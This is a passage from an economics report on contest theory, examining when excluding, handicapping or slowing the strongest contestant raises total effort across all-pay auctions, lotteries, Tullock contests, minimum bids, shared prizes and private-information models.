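The exclusion principle fails in a lottery contest, where r = 1 and each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Fang (2002) showed this in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, which derives the only equilibrium for any number of lobbyists with different strengths. A cap on individual spending can raise the total in an all-pay auction, but not in a lottery.

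The proof is short. Call total effort X, and think of each unit of effort as a raffle ticket. A contestant that holds a share s of the tickets and buys one more raises its chance of winning by about (1 − s)/X, because the new ticket slightly dilutes the ones it already has. For a contestant of strength v, that gain is worth v(1 − s)/X, and the ticket costs 1. The contestant therefore keeps buying until v(1 − s) = X, which makes its share 1 − X/v. If its strength is below X, even its first ticket costs more than it is worth, so it stays out. Every contestant's share is therefore

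max(0, 1 − X/v),

and X must take the value at which the shares add up to 1.

When an active contestant leaves, the remaining shares add up to less than 1 at the old total effort, X. Each share grows only if X falls, so X must fall until the shares add up to 1 again. Removing a contestant who was staying out changes nothing. Total effort therefore never rises, no matter which or how many contestants leave, so a politician who runs a lottery should put everybody on the shortlist.

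With strengths of 30, 16 and 15, total effort is 12.31. The leader contributes 7.26 and wins 59 percent of the time, and the other two together contribute 5.05. Unlike in the all-pay auction, the third contestant takes part, because even a few tickets give it some chance of winning. When the leader leaves, total effort falls 37 percent to 7.74. The other two raise their combined effort from 5.05 to 7.74, but the increase replaces only about a third of what the leader contributed.

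With the leader present, the lottery and the all-pay auction produce almost the same total spending, 12.31 and 12.27. Once the leader is gone, two closely matched contestants in an all-pay auction spend nearly the whole value of the prize, because a slightly higher bid turns a loss into a win. In a lottery, the same two contestants spend about half the prize's value, because slightly more effort only slightly raises the chance of winning. Removing the leader makes both contests more even, but evenness does little to increase spending in a lottery.

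Drugov and Ryvkin show that total effort in a lottery contest between two people is half the harmonic mean of their strengths (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). If the prize is worth the same to both, total effort depends only on their average cost per unit of effort, not on the gap between their costs. For example, if two contestants each have a strength of 10, and one's costs halve while the other's rise by half, their strengths become 20 and 6.67, but total effort stays at 5. Removing a leader with low costs raises the average cost of the remaining contestants and reduces their number, and both changes lower total effort.

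### Spending can rise even in a lottery

Fang's result concerns effort. When contestants' costs differ, total outlay can move in the opposite direction from effort, in a lottery as in an all-pay auction. If all the contestants in a lottery compete for the same prize, their combined outlay as a share of the prize is 1 minus the sum of their squared chances of winning. This share is small when one contestant is almost certain to win.

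In the field with strengths of 30, 16 and 15, removing the leader lowers outlay from 57 to 50 percent of the prize. With strengths of 20, 10 and 6, removing the leader raises outlay from 44 to 47 percent, even though total effort falls from 6.67 to 3.75. With strengths of 100, 10 and 10, it raises outlay from 18 to 50 percent, while total effort falls from 9.52 to 5.

The remaining rivals' combined effort also rises in all these examples, and the share formula implies that it always does when three contestants are active. It can fall only if the third contestant was too weak to take part before the exclusion. For example, with strengths of 10, 10 and 2.5, removing one of the two leaders lowers the others' combined effort from 2.5 to 2. Luck therefore weakens the claim that the remaining rivals will try harder much less than it weakens the claim that total effort will rise.

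### When a little luck changes nothing

As luck enters an all-pay auction, total effort stays exactly the same until r falls to 2, so the exclusion principle does not weaken before then.

The reason is that a contestant's chance of winning responds steeply to its effort. In a Tullock contest, a contestant with a chance p of winning raises that chance by about r(1 − p) percent when it increases its effort by 1 percent. If its effort isn't the highest, p is at most one half, so when r is 2 or more, its chance grows at least as fast as its costs. If such an effort is worth making at all, a larger one is worth more, so the contestant should either try to overtake its strongest opponent or give up. A bidder in an all-pay auction faces much the same choice.

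Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, used a condition of this kind, which for Tullock contests means an r of at least 2. They studied contests with two or more contestants, whom the rules treat alike but who may value the prize differently. They proved that any such contest meeting the condition has a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which the contestants' average efforts and net gains match those in the all-pay auction. Their proof covered only that equilibrium, and others might have had different totals. Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan, in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*, pointed out that nobody had yet described the full set of equilibria.

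*Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives conditions under which every equilibrium has the same payoffs and total effort as the all-pay auction. For a Tullock contest between two unequal contestants, r must be more than 2, according to the summary of two-player results in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022). *Elastic contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) states the general condition, which is that the contest be "sufficiently decisive". In the contests it covers, all contestants except at most one break even, as the leader's rivals do in the all-pay auction.

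The exclusion principle needs a third contestant, and the two-player equilibrium still holds when one is added. The runner-up can at best break even against the leader, so a third contestant who values the prize less and must also beat the runner-up would lose money on any effort and stays out. For every r of 2 or more, the field of 30, 16 and 15 therefore has an equilibrium with the same total effort as in the all-pay auction, and removing the leader raises that total by the same 18 percent.

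Luck still matters a good deal when r is 2. A contestant who makes twice as much effort as its opponent loses one time in five, and one who makes 10 percent more effort wins only 55 percent of the time. The exclusion principle doesn't require the biggest spender to always win, so the fact that it sometimes loses doesn't justify critics in rejecting the principle.

The form of the luck matters as well as the amount. In a Tullock contest, the odds depend on the ratio of efforts, so doubling everyone's effort leaves them unchanged. In other models the odds depend on the difference, so an extra ten hours of work counts the same whether the opponent has worked ten hours or a thousand. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, notes that Che and Gale found a parallel result for these contests, in which one equilibrium has the same average spending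 as the all-pay auction if luck plays a small enough part. But *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, by Ewerhart and Sun, finds that at high and intermediate levels of luck, at most one contestant makes any effort. As long as luck remains that important, removing the leader cannot make the others compete with each other. At most, one weaker contestant becomes the only one making an effort.

### Between the lottery and the all-pay auction

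The principle fails at r = 1 and holds at r = 2, so it must start to hold somewhere in between. The following calculation is this report's own and combines known results for two contestants. It covers the case most favourable to exclusion, in which an overwhelmingly strong leader faces two rivals of equal strength v.

Without the leader, each of the two rivals makes an effort of rv/4, for a total of rv/2. The total rises steadily with r, from half the value of the prize at r = 1 (a lottery) to all of it at r = 2.

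With the leader present, the prize is worth so much to the leader that it pays to keep the rivals out almost entirely. The question is how much effort this takes. Suppose a rival considers an effort of y, which would win with probability p. At the rival's best choice of y, a further 1 percent of effort adds as much in expected winnings as it costs, so r(1 − p)pv = y. The leader needs to work just hard enough that even this best effort only breaks even, which means pv = y. Dividing the first equation by the second gives r(1 − p) = 1, so the rival would win with probability (r − 1)/r. The leader's effort must then be

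v(r − 1)^((r−1)/r) / r.

At r = 1.5, for example, the leader must make an effort of 0.53v to keep a rival from profiting. The rival's best effort is then a third of v, which would win a third of the time and so only break even. The rivals enter very rarely, but often enough to keep the leader from reducing its effort, so total effort is also about 0.53v. When the leader leaves, total effort rises to 0.75v.

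| r | Chance of winning with twice the opponent's effort | Total effort with the leader | Total effort without the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1.00v | 0.50v |
| 1.1 | 68% | 0.74v | 0.55v |
| 1.23 | 70% | 0.62v | 0.62v |
| 1.5 | 74% | 0.53v | 0.75v |
| 1.75 | 77% | 0.51v | 0.88v |
| 2 | 80% | 0.50v | 1.00v |

The two totals cross near r = 1.23. As r rises from 1, two changes favour exclusion. First, the leader can deter its rivals with less effort. In a lottery (r = 1), even a small effort may be worthwhile, so a leader who wants its rivals out has to raise total effort almost to their full strength. At higher values of r, a small effort against a large one is nearly worthless. Second, a contest between equal rivals becomes more intense.

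The published equilibria for two contestants provide a check. Sahm writes ω for the weaker contestant's strength as a share of the stronger one's. When r is at or below a threshold r̄, where r̄ = 1 + ω^r̄, both contestants choose fixed efforts. When r is above r̄ and no greater than 2, the only equilibrium is one Sahm calls semi-mixed, in which one contestant chooses a fixed effort and the other randomises. If the leader is far stronger, ω is close to zero and r̄ is close to 1, so the semi-mixed equilibrium covers almost the whole range in the table.

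For a leader of limited strength, the same steps multiply the total by 1 + a, where a is the runner-up's strength as a share of the leader's. At r = 2, the total is (v/2)(1 + a), the formula for the all-pay auction. At the threshold r̄, it matches Sahm's formula for definite efforts. The total falls as r rises from r̄ to 2, which Sahm reports that Wang proved in 2010.

The smaller the leader's advantage, the more decisive the contest must be for removing the leader to raise total effort. With two equal rivals, removal raises total effort once r passes about 1.29 if the leader is ten times as strong as each rival, 1.56 if it is twice as strong, and 1.81 if it is only a quarter stronger. For strengths of 30, 16 and 15, the threshold is about 1.63. At that value, a contestant who makes twice its opponent's effort wins 76 percent of the time. With these strengths, removing the leader lowers total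 effort from 12.98 to 11.60 at r = 1.5 but raises it from 12.39 to 13.52 at r = 1.75.

These figures assume that only one rival ever takes part against the leader. This is an equilibrium because, as at r = 2, the other rival would lose money by joining in. Equilibria in which both rivals sometimes take part may also exist, and their totals could differ somewhat. Far less is known about larger fields. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies contests with many unequal contestants, each of whom may have a different r. It notes that when r is above 1, economists know very little about whether such contests have an equilibrium. It proves that if enough of the contestants have an r between 1 and 2, deciding whether any set of definite efforts is stable is NP-complete, which means that computer scientists know no fast general method for doing it. Approximate answers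 are easier to find. It would therefore be rash to apply the turning points above, which describe small fields with one leader, to an industry of fifty firms.

### Adding luck instead of excluding the leader

Some organisers can choose how much luck to allow. Sahm's examples include the number of jurors in a lawsuit, technical limits in car racing and the size of the ball in table tennis. An organiser who wants more effort but can't or won't exclude the leader may get it by giving luck a larger role.

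Fang had already compared the lottery with the all-pay auction for two contestants. Epstein and colleagues report that the lottery produces more effort if the stronger contestant is more than about 2.41 times as strong as the weaker one. They then proved that if the two differ at all in strength, some r below 2 produces more effort than the all-pay auction. Sahm showed that total effort rises and then falls as r increases, and that the best r is lower the more unequal the contestants are. Luck keeps the weaker contestant competing, so the stronger one has to keep working to stay ahead.

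For a leader of strength 30 and a runner-up of strength 16, the best r is about 1.41, which gives a total effort of 13.4. This is more than the all-pay auction's 12.27 but less than the 14.53 that the organiser would get by excluding the leader. The extra luck only slightly lowers the leader's chance of winning, from 73 percent to 71 percent.

When the leader is much stronger than the others, adding luck can raise total effort more than excluding the leader does. Suppose the strengths are 1,000, 16 and 15. In an all-pay auction, total effort is about 8.1 with the leader and 14.5 without it. In a lottery with the leader present, it is 15.7, nearly all of it from the leader, who has to buy enough tickets to make everyone else's almost worthless. A politician facing such a lobbyist would collect more by running a lottery than by announcing a shortlist without the favourite. This strengthens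 a point Gale and Stegeman made about other award rules, that a politician with enough freedom to design the contest doesn't need to exclude anyone.

### Contests in which a gap does not discourage

In all the contests so far, including the lottery, a much stronger contestant discourages weaker ones. The case for exclusion depends on this, because removing the strongest contestant can raise total effort only if the others then try harder. In the tournament that Drugov and Ryvkin use as a counterexample, a gap in ability can raise total effort instead.

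Two people compete for a prize. Each one's output is effort plus a random amount, and the higher output wins. The random amounts are distributed so that an extra unit of output always adds the same amount to the chance of winning, whether the opponent is far behind or slightly ahead. Each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. Ability multiplies the effect of a contestant's own effort and reduces the effect of the opponent's. If one contestant is 10 percent more able, the stronger one works 10 percent harder than against an equal, and the weaker one works 9 percent less. Total effort rises by about half a percent. The favourite wins 88 percent of the time but doesn't ease off, because its last unit of effort is worth as much as it would be in a close contest. Drugov and Ryvkin show that, for small gaps in ability, such opposite changes in effort are typical of models in which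 only relative ability matters.

The increase in this example is tiny, and the model applies only to small differences in ability. Kirkegaard (2023), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, studies a contest in which the same independence between opponents also holds for large differences, and it reverses the exclusion principle.

In the mixture model, effort raises a contestant's chance of being good, but performance also depends on luck. One of Kirkegaard's illustrations is a contestant who hires a research team. Putting more effort into the search makes the contestant more likely to pick a good team rather than a bad one. The team's performance is then random, though good teams tend to do better. The best performance wins the prize.

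With two contestants, neither one's best effort depends on what the other does. Suppose a good team beats a bad one 70 percent of the time, and two teams of the same quality are evenly matched. Switching from a bad team to a good one raises a contestant's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent against a bad team, and from 30 to 50 percent against a good one. The gain is 20 points either way, so a weak contestant puts in as much effort against a much stronger opponent as against an equal.

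Inequality between contestants can then raise total effort. In the model, when the chance of getting a good team rises with the square root of effort, each of two contestants makes an effort proportional to the square of its strength. Two contestants with strengths of 15 and 5 therefore make 25 percent more total effort than two with strengths of 10. In a lottery contest, the unequal pair would make less total effort than the equal pair.

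A third contestant does affect the other two. Kirkegaard proves that if three contestants differ only in how much they value the prize, excluding the weakest always leaves total effort at least as high as excluding either of the others. After any exclusion, each remaining contestant's effort depends only on their own strength, so an organiser who excludes anyone should keep the two strongest.

Kirkegaard illustrates this with strengths of 120, 9 and 6. In an all-pay auction, excluding the leader raises total effort from 4.84 to 5. In the mixture model, Kirkegaard assumes that good teams are barely better than bad ones, beating them less than 52 percent of the time. The weakest contestant then has a fair chance of winning with almost no effort, and its presence lowers the return on the others' effort. Excluding the weakest contestant raises total effort from 0.67 to 0.83.

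If the leader left instead, the same equations give a total effort of less than 0.01. The leader had made almost all the effort, and although the two rivals would work about a quarter harder, their combined effort would rise only from about 0.005 to 0.007. Total effort and total output differ here too, since even a contestant who makes no effort fields a team that produces something. Kirkegaard notes that excluding the weakest contestant can therefore reduce combined output while raising total effort.

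## Minimum bids, shared prizes and unknown strengths

The 1993 model leaves out luck by assuming that the politician always gives the favour to the highest bidder. It also assumes that the politician accepts any bid, however small, and has only one prize to award, and that everybody, including the politician, knows how strong each lobbyist is. Economists have since relaxed each of these assumptions, and in most cases excluding the leader becomes less attractive. Some of the changes matter only to a politician who can choose the rules, while others also affect what happens when a leader leaves voluntarily.

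### Making the leader win by a margin

Gale and Stegeman questioned the rule that the highest bid wins. A politician who doesn't care who gets the favour can credibly announce any rule. One very lucrative rule would give the favour to the leader if it bids almost its full strength, and otherwise to one of the other lobbyists at random. A leader with a strength of 30 would then pay nearly 30. But nobody else would pay anything and the leader would always win, so the payment would look like a bribe.

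Their main proposal avoids this by letting the leader win only if its bid beats every other bid by an announced margin. Otherwise, the highest of the other bidders wins. The margin must be smaller than the leader's advantage, v1 − v2, which is 14 when the contestants' values are 30, 16 and 15.

Suppose the margin is 10. In the only equilibrium, the leader adds 10 to whatever it would have bid under the ordinary rule, and the others bid as before. The leader still finds this worthwhile, because a bid slightly above 26 would win for certain and leave it almost 4 ahead. A bid of 5 from the runner-up now beats any leader's bid below 15 instead of below 5, but the leader's bids are also 10 higher. Each lobbyist's chance of winning therefore stays the same, and the politician collects 10 more.

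Total effort under this rule is the ordinary 12.27 plus the margin, so it approaches 26.27 as the margin approaches 14, compared with 14.53 if the leader is excluded. A margin near 14 takes away nearly all of the leader's net gain, so the politician receives, on average, almost the full value of the favour to whoever wins it. Kirkegaard reaches the same total with an entry fee. The leader would pay up to 14 to take part, and the fee wouldn't change anybody's bids.

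A politician who uses the best margin should never exclude the leader, because replacing the stronger finalist with an even stronger one always raises revenue. But excluding the runner-up can raise revenue, since a weaker opponent allows a larger margin. If the leader's strength is 51, the politician collects 45.5 when the runner-up competes and 45.7 when only the leader and the third lobbyist do. Gale and Stegeman prove that the politician should admit only the leader and the weakest lobbyist if the leader's advantage over the runner-up exceeds the weakest lobbyist's strength. Otherwise the politician should admit everyone.

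The politician needs to know only the top two strengths to set the margin, but an error can be expensive. With a margin of 16, a leader bidding its full 30 would beat only bids up to 14, and both rivals are willing to pay more than that to win. The leader therefore has no profitable bid. If it stays out, the other two spend 14.53 in total, the same as if the politician had excluded it.

A much smaller change to the rules may also be enough. In Hirata's *A model of two-stage all-pay auction and the role of commitment*, two unequal lobbyists can pay either early or late. If the politician very slightly favours early payments, revenue comes close to what an ordinary auction would raise, which is 16 when the lobbyists' strengths are 30 and 16. That is also more than exclusion raises.

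These results weaken the exclusion principle as advice, but they don't change the effect of a contestant leaving, which depends on the rule in force. If the highest bid wins and the leader retires, total effort still rises, even if the politician could have collected 26.27 under a different rule. In a research race, there may be nobody who could impose a margin on the leader.

### A minimum bid

A minimum bid, which auction theorists call a reserve price, is the lowest effort that can win the prize. An organiser may set one, but it can also come from the nature of the contest, as when a prototype has to work before anyone will buy it. Minimum bids therefore also matter to the departure question.

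Bertoletti (2016), in *Reserve prices in all-pay auctions with complete information*, finds that a version of the exclusion principle still holds with a minimum bid but fails if the minimum is high enough. The three lobbyists with strengths of 30, 16 and 15 illustrate both results.

With a minimum bid of 10, the leader bids exactly 10 whenever it would have bid less, which is 62.5 percent of the time. Its average bid rises from 8 to 11.13. The runner-up can no longer make small bids, so it stays out 80 percent of the time instead of 47 percent, and its average bid falls from 4.27 to 2.60. Total spending rises by about 1.5. If the leader is absent, the same minimum adds only 0.2, because the other two are so closely matched that they already spend nearly as much as the prize is worth to them.

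In general, a minimum bid of m adds

(m²/2)(1/v2 − 1/v1)

to total effort, as long as the two strongest contestants can both afford it. It adds nothing to a contest between equals and most to a very unequal one. A minimum bid is thus partly a substitute for exclusion, since both raise spending by limiting what a dominant leader can save.

| Minimum bid | Total effort with the leader | Total effort without the leader |
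|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.27 | 14.53 |
| 10 | 13.73 | 14.74 |
| 13.46 | 14.91 | 14.91 |
| 15 | 15.55 | 15.00 |
| 20 | 20.00 | 0 |

Excluding the leader no longer raises total spending once the minimum bid passes about 13.5. Above 16, only the leader can afford to bid, so it pays the minimum and wins. A politician who knew the leader's strength would set the minimum at nearly 30 and get it. In an earlier paper, *On the reserve price in all-pay auctions with complete information*, Bertoletti (2006) argued that the exclusion principle seems to depend on a "weak" seller, meaning one with little bargaining power. The politician in the 1993 model is weak in this sense, because he must accept a bid of a penny if nobody bids more.

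The turning point is close to the rivals' strengths, and it gets closer as the leader's advantage grows. With strengths of 1,000, 16 and 15, removing the leader raises total effort for any minimum up to about 14.95. If the two rivals are equally strong, removal raises the total for every minimum below their strength. A minimum that the rivals can easily meet therefore barely changes the effect of removing the leader, but one they cannot meet reverses it, because all spending stops when the leader leaves.

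### When second place is worth something

The 1993 model assumes that losers get nothing. In *Contests for Priority Access*, Platt (2011) shows that the gain from exclusion can disappear when losers get something, as they do in many contests.

Platt studies goods that are scarce because the law keeps their price low. Would-be tenants of rent-controlled flats, for example, may secretly pay the landlord to move up the waiting list. In the model, each buyer makes a payment that the seller keeps, and the highest payer goes first. That buyer takes as much as it wants at the legal price, the next-highest payer chooses from what is left, and so on. Coming second therefore has value if the first buyer doesn't take everything.

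Buyers compete for the difference in value between the places. If two identical buyers value first place at 50 and second place at 15, each can be sure of at least 15, so they bid as if the prize were worth 35.

Platt's main example has three buyers. A strong buyer would take the entire supply. The other two are weaker and equal, and each would leave something over if it went first. A weaker buyer therefore gets nothing if the strong one goes ahead of it, but can still get the leftovers if it loses only to the other weaker buyer. Suppose first place is worth 60 to the strong buyer and 50 to each weaker one, and the leftovers are worth the same to whoever gets them. Platt's equilibrium formulas then give these totals:

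| Value of the leftovers | All three buyers | Without the strong buyer | Without one weaker buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| 15 | 53.0 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

If the leftovers are worthless, excluding the strong buyer raises total payments, as in the 1993 result. If they are worth 5, a tenth of what first place is worth to the weaker buyers, excluding the strong buyer lowers the total, and the seller would do slightly better by excluding one of the weaker buyers. If they are worth 15, the seller should admit all three.

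A weaker buyer has more to lose from being outbid when the strong buyer competes, because it may win nothing. If the strong buyer is excluded, the two weaker buyers are each sure of first or second prize, so they have less reason to outbid each other.

Platt finds that a larger gap between the strong buyer and the others widens the range in which some exclusion raises total spending. The example also has other equilibria. In one, with leftovers worth 5, a weaker buyer stays out and the total is 47.7, still more than the 45.0 without the strong buyer.

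This result also applies when a contestant leaves, because the value of second place affects how the remaining contestants behave, no matter who set that value. Everyone in Platt's model can compete for second place, whereas a prize reserved for weaker contestants acts as a kind of handicap on the leader.

### An organiser who doesn't know the strengths

To exclude the strongest lobbyist, a politician must know who that is, but the lobbyists may know one another's strengths when the politician does not. Menicucci (2006), in *Banning bidders from all-pay auctions*, shows that the politician can still sometimes gain by admitting two lobbyists at random and excluding the rest. This can happen even if all the lobbyists look identical to the politician, who is only slightly unsure of their strengths.

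For example, suppose each of ten lobbyists has a 99 percent chance of having a strength of 10 and a 1 percent chance of having a strength of 30. If all ten compete, there is a 9 percent chance that exactly one of them is strong. That lobbyist discourages the others, and total effort falls from 10 to at most 6.67. If only two compete, the chance that exactly one is strong is 2 percent. Average total effort is about 9.94 with two lobbyists and at most 9.78 with ten. A politician who can't identify a dominant lobbyist can therefore still raise average effort by limiting the field to two, because a smaller field is less likely to contain one.

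A larger field is also more likely to contain two strong lobbyists, who would spend 30 between them. That almost never happens in this example, but if strong lobbyists were more common, it would happen often enough to make the larger field better.

Bertoletti (2006), in *A note on the Exclusion Principle*, shows that Menicucci's gain cannot occur if the seller thinks the strengths are drawn independently from one distribution with a monotonic hazard rate. The hazard rate at a given level is the likelihood that a contestant's strength is just above that level, given that it isn't below it. In auction theory, "monotonic" usually means that this rate never falls as the level rises. Many standard distributions meet this condition, including the normal and the uniform distribution, the latter making every strength within a range equally likely. For example, with strengths spread uniformly between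 0 and 30, two lobbyists who know each other's strengths spend a total of 8.3 on average, and three spend 13.1.

The example with ten lobbyists violates the condition, because most strengths are exactly 10 and none fall between 10 and 30. Random exclusion can thus raise spending only when strengths follow an unusual pattern, such as many similar contestants and an occasional much stronger one. Bertoletti's 2016 paper finds that the same condition also rules out gains from exclusion when the seller can set a minimum bid. For lobbyists whom the seller expects to differ in strength, Bertoletti has only preliminary results, which suggest that the case for exclusion is weak.

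Contestants who know each other's strengths react to the leader's exit exactly as in the original model, even if the organiser does not know those strengths, because they base their bids on their own knowledge.

### Contestants who don't know each other's strengths

More changes when each contestant knows only its own strength. Its bid can then depend directly on that strength, and it no longer needs to randomise because its rivals can't predict the bid anyway. Weaker contestants have more reason to take part, since the usual favourite may want the prize very little this time.

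Kirkegaard points out that private information invalidates both main steps in the proof of the exclusion principle. When strengths are known and unequal, only the top two contestants bid, and their total spending falls as the leader gets stronger. With private information, a third contestant may bid too, and making one of two equal contestants slightly stronger raises the total.

Kirkegaard describes each contestant by the highest strength it could have. Suppose this maximum is 16 for both, and each one's actual strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 16. Together they spend 5.33 on average. If one contestant's maximum rises, total spending rises until that maximum is about 12 times the other's. The total then declines towards 8, so equal contestants spend the least here, even though they spend the most when strengths are known.

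This is because the weaker contestant has to bid more to keep up with a stronger rival when it wants the prize badly, though it may bid less when it cares little about the prize. If the contestants differ only slightly, the increase outweighs the decrease on average.

Kirkegaard calls complete information a "knife-edge" because any amount of private information makes a small advantage raise total effort. But an overwhelming advantage still reduces spending if rivals know each other's strengths fairly well. Two contestants whose strengths are almost certain to be close to 16 spend nearly 16 in total. If one of them is instead overwhelmingly strong, they spend about 8, just as with complete information. Kirkegaard's results cover only two contestants, and he notes that they don't refute the exclusion principle, because a counterexample would need at least three.

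Dimitri (2012), in *On the "Exclusion Principle" in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, studies exclusion in the simplest model with private information. In that model, an organiser who wants the largest total of bids would not exclude anyone, but one who wants the highest single bid might. Dimitri presents this as the reverse of the result for complete information.

When all the strengths come from the same distribution, average total effort equals the average strength of the second-strongest contestant, which rises with every contestant admitted. If strengths are spread uniformly between 0 and 30, average total effort is 10 with two contestants and 15 with three.

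If the organiser wants to maximise the highest bid, the best number of contestants depends on how their strengths are distributed. *The Role of Prescreening in Auctions with Predictions* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a family of distributions in which the chance that a contestant's strength is below a fraction x of the maximum is x to the power c. A larger c puts more contestants near the top. An organiser who admits contestants at random should admit everyone if c is 3 or less, and only two if c is above about 5.4. Fewer contestants are better when they are likely to be strong and closely matched. With complete information, removing a sufficiently dominant leader can also raise the highest bid.

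An organiser may also have reason to think, before bidding starts, that some contestants are stronger than others. Gale and Stegeman suggest that the organiser may then benefit from putting some contestants at a disadvantage, but not from excluding them, because it can build anything it knows about the contestants into the rule for awarding the prize.

### Screening out the weak

Organisers increasingly have data for judging entrants in advance. Sun and colleagues model an organiser with a predictor, such as a machine-learning model trained on past bids. The predictor reveals a contestant's true strength with some known probability and otherwise gives a random guess. The organiser announces the number of places and fills them with the contestants who look strongest.

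The organiser maximises total effort by admitting only two contestants if the predictor is perfect and the contest has a well-behaved equilibrium, and by admitting everyone if the predictor is useless. In an example with seven contestants, most of them probably weak, Sun and colleagues find that perfect screening down to two raises total effort by 31 percent.

Turning away weak lobbyists changes nothing in the 1993 model. But when each lobbyist's strength is private information, a finalist learns from being admitted that its opponents are also among the strongest, so it bids more. The gain from higher bids is larger than the loss from having fewer bidders.

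The size of this effect depends on what the finalists learn. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies contest platforms such as Kaggle, where AI tools have contributed to a surge in entries. In the paper's model, the organiser admits the most able contestants and announces the cut-off score, the ability of the best contestant turned away. For a given set of prizes, total performance is then the same however many contestants are admitted, because the finalists' extra effort exactly replaces the effort of those excluded.

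The highest performance does depend on the shortlist. As in the same researchers' 2025 model, two finalists and a single prize are best, at least in a very large field, where they raise the highest performance by a third compared with no shortlist. This matches the contest between equals with known strengths, because the finalists from a large field are all close to the maximum ability. Equal contestants spend the same total however many there are, but their highest bid falls as their number grows.

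Both organisers keep the strongest contestant, so even the 31 percent gain is evidence for a different kind of exclusion. The models also do not cover the case where contestants know that the favourite has gone but are still unsure of one another's strengths.

The table compares these results with the original assumptions. The third column is for an organiser who wants the most total effort, and the last is for a leader who leaves without the organiser's involvement.

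| Original assumption | Change | Should the organiser exclude the leader? | Effect of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest bid wins | The leader must win by a margin (Gale and Stegeman) | Never, with the best margin | The original result still holds wherever the highest bid wins |
| Luck plays no part | Luck helps decide the winner | Never in a lottery, but sometimes if the contest is decisive enough | Depends on decisiveness in the same way |
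| Any bid can win | There is a minimum bid (Bertoletti) | Sometimes, if the minimum is low enough | Total effort can fall, and stops if no rival can meet the minimum |
| Losers get nothing | Second place has value (Platt) | Only if second place is worth little | Total effort falls if second place is worth enough |
| The organiser knows the strengths | Only the contestants know them (Menicucci; Bertoletti) | It cannot identify the leader; admitting two at random pays only for unusual distributions | Same as in the original model |
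| Contestants know each other's strengths | Each knows only its own (Kirkegaard; Dimitri) | No, in the simplest case | Unsettled for three or more contestants |
| Contestants know each other's strengths | The organiser also screens entrants (Sun and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | No; it turns away the weakest, which raises the total or leaves it unchanged | Not covered by these models |

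## Slowing, capping or pausing the strongest contestant

Removing the leader is the most drastic way to restrain it. A regulator could instead weaken the leader by making its effort more expensive or its prize less valuable. Partial exclusion keeps the leader in the contest but reserves part of the prize for its rivals. A spending cap limits how much each contestant may spend. A temporary absence keeps the leader out for a while but lets it keep its progress. In an all-pay auction, the first three of these alternatives can raise total effort by more than removal does.

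### Weakening the leader

Suppose a tax or a slow approval process makes each unit of the leader's effort more expensive, so its strength falls from 30 while its rivals stay at 16 and 15. The formulas for the all-pay auction give these average efforts:

| Leader's strength | Leader's effort | Effort of the rival with 16 | Effort of the rival with 15 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.00 | 4.27 | 0 | 12.27 |
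| 20 | 8.00 | 6.40 | 0 | 14.40 |
| 16 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0 | 16.00 |
| 15.5 | 7.51 | 7.75 | 0 | 15.26 |
| 14 | 0 | 7.50 | 7.03 | 14.53 |

As the leader is slowed, total effort rises until the leader is level with the runner-up, then falls. Below a strength of 15, the former leader is the weakest of the three and bids nothing, so slowing it that far has the same effect as removing it. At any strength between 15 and about 19.6, total effort is higher than without the leader.

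Because the leader's bids depend only on the runner-up's strength, its effort stays at 8 as the tax rises until the two contestants are equally strong, even though each unit of effort then costs it almost twice as much. At that point the tax has eliminated the leader's net gain of 14 and cut its chance of winning from 73 to 50 percent. All the extra effort comes from the runner-up, which used to stay out 47 percent of the time and now always bids.

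Slowing the leader to the second contestant's level can raise total effort even where removing the leader would not, because the resulting effort doesn't depend on the third contestant. With strengths of 1,000, 10 and 6, removing the leader lowers total effort from 5.05 to 4.80, while slowing it to match the second contestant raises total effort to 10.

Parity still raises the rivals' effort less than removing the leader does. With strengths of 30, 16 and 15, the rivals' combined effort rises from 4.27 to 8 at parity and to 14.53 after removal. Parity has the larger effect on the other measures. The average highest effort rises from 9.42 to 10.67 at parity, compared with 9.84 after removal. If the three compete for the same prize and differ only in their costs, their combined outlay rises from 53 percent of the prize to 100 percent at parity, compared with 94 percent after removal.

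Total effort has no such peak in a lottery contest. Weakening the leader from 30 to 16 lowers total effort from 12.31 to 10.43, and removing the leader lowers it further, to 7.74.

An organiser can also weaken the leader by counting only part of its effort. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2018) reports that the best such discount yields total spending equal to the average of the two highest strengths, which is 23 for strengths of 30 and 16. In that example, each unit of the leader's effort counts as 16/30 of a unit. The leader puts in 15 units on average, of which 8 count, and the runner-up puts in 8. A rule that makes the leader less productive can therefore nearly double the resources the leader uses without changing its useful output.

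### Reserving part of the prize

The Booker Prize was originally open only to novelists from Britain, Ireland, the Commonwealth and Zimbabwe, who also competed with American novelists for readers and recognition. Dahm uses it as an example of a prize reserved for some contestants alongside a competition open to all. The model has one stronger contestant and two weaker ones of equal ability. Each makes a single effort. The highest effort wins the open part of the prize, and the higher of the two weaker contestants' efforts wins the reserved part, so a weaker contestant can win both.

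Suppose the strengths are 30, 16 and 16. If the organiser reserves a share β of the prize, the leader can win only the rest, and its strength falls to 30 × (1 − β). The weaker contestants can still win everything, so they keep their strength of 16. All three are level when β is 14/30, or 47 percent. In general, this critical share is

(leader's ability − rivals' ability) / leader's ability.

If the reserved share is larger than this, the leader gives up and total effort is 16, just as if the organiser had barred the leader. When the critical share is one sixth, for example, reserving a fifth of the prize is enough to keep the leader away. Dahm points out that this helps an organiser who cannot exclude anyone openly, for legal or ethical reasons.

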